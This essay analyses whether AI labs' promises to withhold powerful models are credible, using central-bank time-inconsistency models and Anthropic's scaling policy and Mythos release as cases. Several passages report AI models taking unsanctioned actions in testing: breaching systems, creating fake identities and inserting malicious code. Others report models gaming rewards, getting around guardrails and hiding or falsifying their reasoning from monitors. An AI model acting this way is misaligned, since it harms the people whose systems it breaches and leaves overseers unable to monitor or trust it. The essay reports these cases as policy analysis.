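# How an AI lab can make a promise to withhold a model believable to outsiders

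## What a lab promises when it withholds a model

A restraint commitment is a public promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to keep a trained model from general release for a set time or until stated conditions hold. Such promises became a practical concern in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of the Claude and GPT models, each delayed or restricted models that they thought might be dangerous. A company that makes such a promise usually keeps the power to reverse it, and a model that it considered too risky to sell may look very profitable within months. To judge how far to trust the promise, outsiders therefore need to know what the lab is holding back, why, and exactly what it has said.

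### Models, weights and release

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs, such as a question or a piece of code, into useful outputs. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful models, defines a "model weight" as one of these adjustable numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Users of a commercial chatbot never receive the weights. They send text to the developer's computers and get text back, so the developer can refuse a request, add a filter or close an account.

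A finished model can be in one of three states: internal use, restricted access or general release. In internal use, only the lab runs the model, for research, coding or training other models. Anthropic disclosed one such model, which it calls Model 2, in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision). Under restricted access, named outside organisations can use the model once the lab has vetted them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it through verification programmes. General release means that any paying or registered user can use the model,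 or that the lab publishes the weights. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on the same day as Mythos 5.2, is on general release.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. One set of weights can therefore be on general release in one form and limited to chosen partners in another. In practice, the lab also uses the models it sells. Here, a "withheld model" is any model that its developer keeps from general release, even if the developer or a few chosen partners are using it.

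The two forms of general release differ in how far a lab can undo them. A lab that sells access can stop selling it, which ends further use but does not undo what users have already done with the model. Anthropic has had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives, according to Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026). If a lab publishes the weights, people copy them and the lab cannot get the copies back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the developer then loses the ability to revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Closed labs have a commercial interest in that argument, as their critics point out, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the spread of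 risk from released weights as irreversible, and the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove. Supporters of open models do not really dispute this loss of control, and they count it as a strength that no single company can control who uses a model. Theft of the weights would have the same result as publication, so a lab can fail to keep a model withheld without deciding to release it.

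### Why labs withhold

Labs most often give misuse as their reason for withholding a model. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its preparedness framework, which sets out the company's own risk thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three weeks later OpenAI said that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and that it would still release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Several companies also added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 after tests failed to rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The first delay to Astra and the biology safeguards were both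 responses to a danger that the companies had not demonstrated but could not rule out. A better test can remove that kind of reason even if the model does not change.

A delay can also give defenders time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in one Anthropic test, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a known weakness in the core of Windows. Few organisations can install a fix that fast. If the lab first gives the model to people who maintain important software, they can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. This reason for withholding the model ends once the fixes are in place.

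Loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot reliably stop it, is a harder case. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Withholding the models from customers would not have prevented these incidents, because they all happened in testing.

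Finally, a lab may do better by keeping a model to itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure of a fourfold average gain in productivity among staff who used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier withheld model. A lab with that kind of help can hope to build its next model sooner, while rivals that cannot buy access get no such help. Outsiders often cannot tell what the motive is. In the case of Model 2, Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it plausible that the model was specialised for internal tasks, but also that it was too dangerous to release or that Anthropic did not want to speed up others. He noted that it scored 62.8% on a test of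 how far models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The motive matters to anyone relying on the decision, because a lab that withholds a model for commercial reasons has a strong incentive to release it when the market changes.

### Who relies on the promise

Defenders are the most exposed if a lab breaks its promise. A hospital or bank that expects six months before a powerful hacking tool reaches the public will schedule its repairs over six months. If the lab releases the tool after two months, most of the repairs will be unfinished. The hospital might have been safer with no promise, because it would have hurried.

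Labs and governments both set their pace partly by what they expect their rivals to do. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States cannot pause because China will not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A promise of restraint that nobody believes does nothing to weaken that argument.

Governments also have to decide whether voluntary restraint is enough or they should legislate. A legislator who trusts a lab's promise may leave a gap in the law that takes years to fill. Governments have already intervened in individual releases. The Trump administration, for example, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*).

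Customers want to know which models they will be able to build on, and investors want to know which ones will earn money. In September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street of their growth while assuring governments of their caution. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) puts the exposure of the biggest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds to frontier AI in the trillions. These audiences want different things from a promise to withhold a model. An investor may be pleased that a lab can stop withholding a model whenever it likes, while a hospital worries about the same freedom.

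None of these groups can see much of what they are judging. When a product misbehaves in public, customers and journalists notice, and the company often fixes it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use generates no such signals. California's law narrows the gap only a little. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but the law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so a purely internal model needs no report. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests. The public learns about unreleased models mainly from what the labs choose to announce. Anthropic, for example, reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had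 raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. This is good evidence that a very capable model exists, but it doesn't show who can use the model or how long Anthropic means to withhold it.

### The Axios report of November 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on November 24, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to stop releasing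 future frontier models to the public and use them only internally.

The sources gave two technical reasons. First, much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety guardrails. Second, researchers have long monitored models by reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced internal models reportedly hide some of that reasoning or produce a misleading version of it.

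Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are among the staff of two large companies, and alarmed employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But the account fits the testing incidents earlier in the year, and it bears directly on promises to withhold. Employees who knew far more than the public about what a release would involve told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and they were not confident that restraint would last.

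In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

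Anthropic's point seems right, and it limits what any promise to withhold can achieve, because a lab could keep the promise and still run the risks of using the model internally. Charnock and colleagues list the risks that earlier research has identified. A model may exploit its access to weights and training systems, outsiders may steal or sabotage it, and a few insiders may misuse it with nobody watching. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could also tamper with safety research or poison the training data of its successors.

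### Plans, predictions and commitments

Labs talk about future releases in three ways that sound alike. A plan is what the lab intends at the moment. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote of Model 2, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." If Anthropic released Model 2 next spring, that sentence would still have been true when the company wrote it. A prediction is what the speaker expects to happen, including what the speaker expects to do. A lab whose prediction turns out wrong hasn't broken a promise. OpenAI's remark that its new requirements could slow releases is a weak prediction, since "could" is compatible with no slowing at all. The Anthropic spokesperson's statement that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" is more or less a prediction too.

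In a commitment, a lab names an act it will not perform and says how long or until what event it will hold off, so that acting earlier counts as a breach. Neither company's reply to Axios met this standard. Anthropic's delay to training was an action, which is better evidence of seriousness than a statement, but it does not bind the company next time. Anthropic came closer to a commitment in April 2026, when it refused to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous capabilities, because that statement at least included a condition.

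A lab does nothing wrong by announcing a plan to withhold a model. Plans are useful, and a lab that is unsure what it will do should not pretend to be certain. But problems arise when a defender or a legislator relies on the plan as a commitment.

Even a real commitment may not be believed. Mowshowitz explains why he takes the labs' risk thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that looked harmless, he would expect the lab to change the threshold or get around it. He would also expect a lab to withhold an obviously dangerous model that technically stayed below the threshold. He credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with release decisions that seem good to him so far, but he objects that a commitment is supposed to hold precisely when its maker has come to think it should not count. He is describing trust in the labs' judgment, which outsiders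 can have without any promise.

A promise is credible here when outsiders believe it because they can see that the lab will have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. Sincerity is not enough. Suppose a lab promises in good faith to withhold a model for a year, and in the seventh month a competitor releases something similar and large customers begin to leave. The executives who made the promise may have gone, and those who remain may believe the danger has passed. Whether the lab keeps its promise then depends on what it would lose by releasing the model and whether it can release it at all. Outsiders who can assess both in advance have reason to believe the promise without relying on anyone's character. Credibility is also a matter of degree, since a promise that would survive a slow quarter might not survive a funding crisis.

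Monetary economists have worked on this problem for about fifty years. A central bank, which sets a country's interest rates, gains by promising low inflation, because firms and workers who believe the promise will set moderate prices and wages. Once they have done so, the bank can raise employment for a while by letting inflation run higher, so the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out (economists call this time inconsistency). Firms and workers expect this, so they trust the promise less. An AI lab that announces restraint is in much the same position, and central banks have long experience of trying to make such promises believable. The comparison has one serious flaw, which is that a lab cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. A central bank that lets inflation rise can bring it down again by raising interest rates, though this often causes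 a recession, and can slowly win back the public's trust. Fear for its reputation may still deter a lab from publishing, but because the lab cannot reverse a release, the safeguards on a promise about weights have to work the first time.

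## Measuring the temptation to break the promise

The more a lab would gain by breaking its promise, the stronger those safeguards must be. Economists have a method for estimating this gain for a central bank, and most of it also applies to a lab that withholds a model.

### Why the best plan stops being best

The standard statement of time inconsistency comes from Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They call a policy consistent if in each period the policymaker does what is best given all earlier decisions, and later policymakers will choose in the same way. The paper shows that such a policy generally gives a worse result than a plan fixed at the start, because what people do today depends partly on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. A plan fixed at the start can take into account how these expectations affect what people do. A policymaker who decides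 again tomorrow has no reason to consider that effect, because people have already acted.

One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses, but where the government ought to protect any houses that are built with dams and levees. If the government said it would never build levees, and people believed it, the plain would stay empty. But builders expect the government to want to protect families once they have moved in, so they build the houses, and the army engineers later build the levees. Patents have the same structure. A government does well to promise inventors a monopoly, but once the invention exists, it would do better to cancel the monopoly and let everyone use the idea.

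The temptation arises in these examples even though nobody is short-sighted or dishonest. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal and that the policymaker weighs the whole future correctly. But nothing makes a later policymaker count how expectations of the later decision affected earlier behaviour. A sincere lab has the same difficulty, because much of its promise's effect comes early, when a rival decides not to rush or a hospital plans its repairs. Months later, the lab mostly sees what it would lose by waiting longer.

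Customers can increase the temptation, as the builders do. If customers expect the lab to break its promise, some will wait for the withheld model instead of signing with a competitor. The more customers wait, the more the lab earns by releasing it.

### The gain from cheating

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned the argument into arithmetic. Write π for the inflation that the central bank chooses and πᵉ for the inflation that people expected. In each period the bank wants to keep this cost as low as possible:

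cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first part is the harm from inflation. It grows with the square of inflation, so doubling inflation quadruples the harm, and the number a sets its scale. The second part is the benefit from unexpected inflation, which temporarily raises employment and shrinks the real value of the government's debts. The number b sets the benefit per point of unexpected inflation.

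If the bank can bind itself to a rule, people expect whatever inflation the rule prescribes. Inflation then surprises no one and does only harm, so the best rule is zero inflation, which reduces the harm to zero.

Under discretion, the bank chooses inflation afresh, taking the public's expectations as given. Raising inflation adds to the harm at the rate aπ and to the benefit at the rate b, so the bank chooses π = b/a, where the two are equal. But the public can do the same calculation and expects b/a from the start. Inflation then surprises no one and doesn't raise output or employment, but it still causes harm of b²/(2a).

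Suppose people believe in the rule and expect zero inflation, but the bank cheats by again choosing b/a. The harm is still b²/(2a), but this time all the inflation is a surprise, which brings a benefit of b²/a. The net cost is therefore −b²/(2a). Compared with keeping the rule, the bank gains b²/(2a), which Barro and Gordon call the temptation.

With a = 1 and b = 4, discretion gives 4% inflation and a cost of 8, following the rule gives a cost of zero, and cheating on the rule gives a gain of 8. Cheating gives the best result, but the bank can't get that result regularly, because people who understand its incentives stop expecting zero inflation.

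### From a central bank to a lab

| Term | Central bank | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| π | Inflation that the bank chooses | How widely the lab opens access to the model (zero means no outside access) |
| πᵉ | Inflation that people expect | Access that outsiders expect and prepare for |
| a | Harm from inflation | Harm from release, so far as the lab bears it or cares about it |
| b | Gain from each point of surprise inflation | Gain from each step of release that others did not prepare for |
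| b/a | Inflation without a binding rule | Access that outsiders expect from a lab with no binding promise |
| b²/(2a) | Gain from breaking a promise that people believe | The same |

The parameter b fits an AI lab least well, because a central bank in this model gains only from surprise, whereas a lab also earns money from a release that everybody expected. Surprise can bring the lab further benefits, such as a market in which rivals have held back, or a few months without a law that legislators had put aside. To include the ordinary profit, one can extend Barro and Gordon's model by adding a benefit of cπ, where c is the ordinary profit from each step of access. If outsiders believe a lab's promise of zero access, the lab then gains (b + c)²/(2a) by breaking it. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 2, the temptation rises from 8 to 18.

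Ordinary profit also weakens the lab's reason to want a binding promise. Under discretion its cost becomes (b² − c²)/(2a), which is negative when c is larger than b. Such a lab does better selling the model without anyone's trust than withholding it with everyone's trust. For its promise to hold, trust has to benefit the lab in some other way, perhaps by persuading regulators to leave it alone or by attracting researchers.

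The number a is also a problem. Barro and Gordon give the central bank the same preferences as the public, so it counts all the harm from inflation. A lab bears some of the harm from a release through lawsuits, lost customers and the consciences of its staff, but strangers bear much of the rest. This lowers a, which raises both the access outsiders should expect and the lab's gain from breaking a promise.

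Finally, the formula is a fair guide to staged access but a poor one to publishing weights. A lab can widen restricted access gradually, much as inflation can rise by a tenth of a point, but it publishes weights all at once and cannot take them back.

### When the promise holds

A central bank that cheats this year faces the same public next year. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a surprise people expect the discretionary rate, b/a, for one period and then trust the bank again. The bank therefore loses b²/(2a) one period later, the same amount it gained by cheating. The present value of that loss is δb²/(2a), where the discount factor δ is the present value of one dollar next period. Since δ is below one, the discounted loss is always smaller than the gain, so a promise of zero inflation is not credible.

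A weaker promise can be credible even when a promise of zero inflation is not. The lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly announce is (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is about 5% of the discretionary rate when δ = 0.9. The bank does better by announcing that rate and keeping to it than by announcing zero, which nobody would believe.

Nothing in the theory fixes how long people stay distrustful, and Barro and Gordon admit that they cannot say which length would prevail. If the bank could restore its reputation at once, reputation would have no force. If people never forgave a breach, the bank would suffer the loss in every later period, and the sum δ + δ² + δ³ and so on comes to δ/(1 − δ). That gives a simple test for a lab. Let G be the one-off gain from releasing the model early, and V the value to the lab, each quarter, of having outsiders believe its promises. The promise holds if

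G < δ/(1 − δ) × V

In an illustrative case, G is $3 billion and V is $0.4 billion. At δ = 0.95, the future value of trust is 19 × $0.4 billion, or $7.6 billion, which is more than G, so the lab keeps its word. At δ = 0.85, that value falls to about $2.27 billion, and the lab releases the model. The lab's choice changes at a δ of about 0.88.

How long outsiders would hold a breach against the lab matters nearly as much. Even at δ = 0.95, the promise fails with these figures unless they would do so for about ten quarters. Two and a half years is a long time in an industry where a model can look old after six months.

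Fear of being overtaken can easily account for the gap between a δ of 0.95 and one of 0.85. A lab discounts the future partly because money now can earn interest, and partly because its reputation may later be worth nothing. If r is the interest rate per quarter and h is the chance per quarter that rivals leave the lab so far behind that nobody cares what it promises, then δ = (1 − h)/(1 + r). With interest at 2% a quarter, a δ of 0.95 corresponds to a 3% chance of being left that far behind each quarter. A δ of 0.85 corresponds to 13%, or more than 40% over a year. Executives at a lab with a narrow lead could well believe the risk is that high. Barro and Gordon similarly expected governments at war to care less about next year and so inflate more.

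Competition also raises G, and a lab that fears rivals' releases has less to lose by breaking its promise. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models two labs whose systems improve with time, where the first to release takes the larger share of the market. The larger that share, the earlier both labs release, and both release before the date that would be best for society. Qi finds that voluntary commitments can still hold if each lab can observe the other's commitment and detect a breach.

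Both G and δ change over time. Barro and Gordon study a version of their model where the benefit of surprise varies, and find that a rule is credible only if the temptation never exceeds the expected punishment in any situation that can arise. An outsider should therefore estimate G for the quarter when breaking the promise would be most tempting, say just after a rival's launch or just before a large funding round. An estimate based on an average quarter will make the promise look safer than it is.

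V is the hardest figure to estimate, because trust has no market price. It is easier to calculate how large V must be for the lab to keep its promise. If G is $3 billion, trust must be worth at least $0.16 billion a quarter at δ = 0.95, and at least $0.53 billion at δ = 0.85. An analyst can then ask whether customers, staff or political allies would leave over a breach, and whether losing them would cost the lab that much.

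### When outsiders do not know the lab's type

The calculations so far assume that outsiders know what the lab wants. *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), by David Backus and John Driffill, drops the equivalent assumption about central banks. In its model, a bank is either tough and never creates surprise inflation, or weak and tempted in the way Barro and Gordon described. The public doesn't know which, but initially assigns some probability to the bank being tough.

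This gives a weak bank a reason to imitate a tough one, since a single burst of high inflation would reveal its type for good. It keeps inflation low while it still has many periods in which to benefit from the public's doubt. As the end approaches, it becomes increasingly likely to exploit that doubt by inflating. Both types of bank keep inflation low in the early years, so low inflation then is weak evidence about a bank's type.

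Outsiders can use the same reasoning to judge how much to learn from a lab's past restraint. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a lab would keep its promise however much it could gain by breaking it, and the lab then goes a quarter without releasing the model. If an opportunistic lab would also have held back that quarter with 90% probability, their estimate should rise only to about 22%. If that probability was 30%, their estimate should rise to about 45%. Outsiders therefore learn little about whether a lab would withhold a model that would sell well from seeing it withhold one that would have sold badly.

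Barro and Gordon note that their trust mechanism breaks down if everyone knows when the game ends. In the last period the bank has no reputation left to protect, so people who foresee this lose confidence in the period before, and so on back to the start. Central banks have no obvious last period, but a lab may think it has one if it believes that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced system will stay ahead for good. For that lab, δ falls towards zero just when the withheld model is most powerful.

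Central bankers put less faith in formal devices than theory might suggest. For *Central-Bank Credibility* (2000), Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, surveyed 53 academic economists and the heads of 84 central banks. They rated a record of honesty and the bank's independence among the most important sources of credibility, and put binding rules and personal financial incentives for central bankers near the bottom. These are opinions, and central bankers benefit from a view of credibility that leaves them free to act. Even so, people who had run central banks thought the public judges a bank mainly by whether it has done what it said. That is awkward for AI labs, which have had only a few years to build a record and few occasions when keeping a promise required a large sacrifice.

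### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has the longest record of such a promise, because it has published each version of its scaling policy since September 2023 with an account of the changes. Under the policy, if a model could do certain dangerous things, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of protections in place, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The first version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed the company to pause scaling its models or delay deploying them whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level.

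Anthropic presented this as a promise that did not depend on anyone else. In its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that these were protocols "we are unilaterally adopting", and called the pause perhaps their most notable part. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy's first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

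Anthropic made two smaller policy updates in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels. The same update added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. In May Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level for models that might help people with modest resources make biological weapons. Previously, the only insiders the standard excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic judged that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger.

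Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month, so both changes eased a requirement shortly before Anthropic had to meet it. The timing alone proves little, since a company naturally rereads its rules when it is about to apply them. But Anthropic had a second reason to welcome the May change, and perhaps to make it. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its rewriting, said when explaining the later rewrite that protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The changelog gives only the argument about the threat.

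The main promise remained after these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the demanding safeguards are only recommendations. It kept a commitment to delay when it has a clear lead with a very capable model, and when all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk. It also added regular public reports on the risks of its models, including some internal models, and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

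In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and a single company might be unable to achieve the higher safeguards. On the last point, it cited a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

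Parts of Karnofsky's account read like an example of this temptation. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed the line could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgments, but his account shows that a promise can corrupt the measurements it depends on. The central bank model leaves out this problem because everyone in it can see the inflation rate.

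At ASL-3, G was modest. Anthropic says that it met that standard alone and at reasonable cost, and it kept its promise there. At the higher thresholds, G had become enormous because it included years of lost development. A lab with a finite V would keep its promise while G was modest and withdraw it before keeping it became ruinous, as Anthropic did.

V was not zero either. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people decided whether to support Anthropic partly based on its promises, and that breaking them makes later cooperation harder, both with the company and between labs and governments. One commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise.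 Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this and that he had written about escape clauses from the beginning. He accepts, however, that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

The punishment has been uneven, however. Mowshowitz now treats the company's commitments as statements of intent. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable on closer study, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and partly because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. If many outsiders react as Williams and Freund did, a lab loses less trust by openly rewriting a promise than by breaking it. Openness deserves some reward, but a lab that can rewrite its promise with little loss of trust will be tempted to do that instead, and G then has to be compared with this smaller loss.

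### Temptation or a change of mind

A lab will drop its promise if it learns that the promise does no good, or if it finds that keeping it means giving up too much. Either way, it will probably say it has learned lessons, so to tell which reason is the real one, outsiders have to look for evidence that would differ between the two cases.

One check is whether the evidence was new. Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests seems to pass. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months after the company activated ASL-3, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still could not show whether the biological risk was high or low. Some commenters objected that the thresholds had always been vague, but others asked who had proposed better ones in advance, and nobody in the exchange could point to any. The other reasons do less well. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent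 discovery, and he had believed from the start that security against states was out of reach if powerful AI came very soon. Anthropic also feared that a careful lab would pause while careless ones set the pace, but it writes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The direction of the changes is informative too. People who revise their views honestly can't predict which way new evidence will push them, so over several years some revisions should make the promise more costly to the lab. If an outsider could have predicted every important revision from the lab's commercial interests, temptation is the better explanation. Gallagher notes that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, based on the economics of the industry, that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic has made its policy stricter in some ways. In April 2026, for example,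 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside review of its risk reports. But these changes add scrutiny and paperwork without requiring the company to give up a profitable release.

It also matters whether the lab used the exit it had announced. If Anthropic had used the one in the second version of its policy, outsiders could have checked whether another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy instead. Karnofsky argues that using the clause in the present political climate would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other labs that they could scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He may be right about the politics, but the rewrite left outsiders to assess the company's reasoning instead of checking whether an event had happened. This is one argument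 for stating reversal conditions in advance, despite the loss of flexibility.

Timing is harder to interpret. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said in a note on its policy page that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that requirement. This looks bad, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and Anthropic had just published a report on sabotage risks from its newest model without waiting for a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. An early announcement at least lets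 people who relied on the promise make other plans.

The record fits time inconsistency better than a change of mind, although Anthropic did learn something about the limits of its tests. Most of the considerations it cited in 2026 were already available in 2023, but by 2026 the losses from keeping the promise were much closer. Anthropic need not have acted in bad faith, and Karnofsky may be right that a lone pause would have done little good. But an outsider who had estimated G and δ in 2023 would still have had good reason to doubt the promise, even if the people who made it were sincere.

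Mowshowitz has said that if Anthropic pauses for an extended period and gives up something important to do so, he will say publicly that he was wrong about the company. The training delay that Anthropic described to Axios in November 2026 could count towards that, depending on how long it lasted and what the company gave up.

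## Wording the promise so that a breach can be recognised

Fear for its reputation restrains a lab only if outsiders can tell when it has broken its word. With a loosely worded promise to withhold a model, some people will call an early release a breach and others will say the text allowed it. The lab then loses the trust of the first group only. If q is the share of trust it would lose, the earlier test of whether the promise holds becomes

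G < q × δ/(1 − δ) × V

where G is the one-off gain from releasing early, V is the value each quarter of having outsiders believe the lab, and δ is the discount factor. With the earlier figures of $3 billion for G, $0.4 billion for V and 0.95 for δ, the lab keeps its word only if q is above about 39%. Vague wording can therefore sink a promise that the lab would otherwise have found worth keeping.

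### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company first spent 24 hours checking that it was unlikely to damage internal systems. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made the model's abilities public and announced a programme to give defenders access to it. The programme had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model through Anthropic's own interface or three cloud services, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work.

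In its announcement, Anthropic distinguished between the model and its class. It wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available," but said its "eventual goal" was for users "to safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". It said this would require safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it would first try new safeguards on a weaker model. That model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out on 16 April.

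On 22 May Anthropic mentioned a general release of Mythos-class models "in the near future", and on 28 May it gave the timing as the coming weeks. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to around 200. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement.

Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Only Anthropic's partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted. Apart from a suspension that the US government ordered that month, this division has continued through Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

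On one reading, Anthropic kept its promise. It never put Mythos Preview on general release, and it had said in April that it hoped to release models of the same class once it had the safeguards. By June it had some evidence that the safeguards worked. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and had not found one. The risk of cyberattacks had been the main reason for withholding the model, and if the classifiers worked, the public got no more help with them than Opus 4.8 would give. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the April passage on his blog and took it to mean that trusted teams would have extra time to get ahead of the risks, which he thought was a reasonable trade-off. Someone who had read the whole passage could have predicted roughly what happened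 in June, though not the date.

Others had understood Anthropic to be holding back the technology itself. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) described Mythos as a model Anthropic had called too dangerous for the general public, and a caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) described it similarly. TestingCatalog (2026), which follows AI products, called the May statement a notable shift from the earlier framing. Axios contrasted a model for which no existing safeguards were sufficient with the release of a public version less than three months later.

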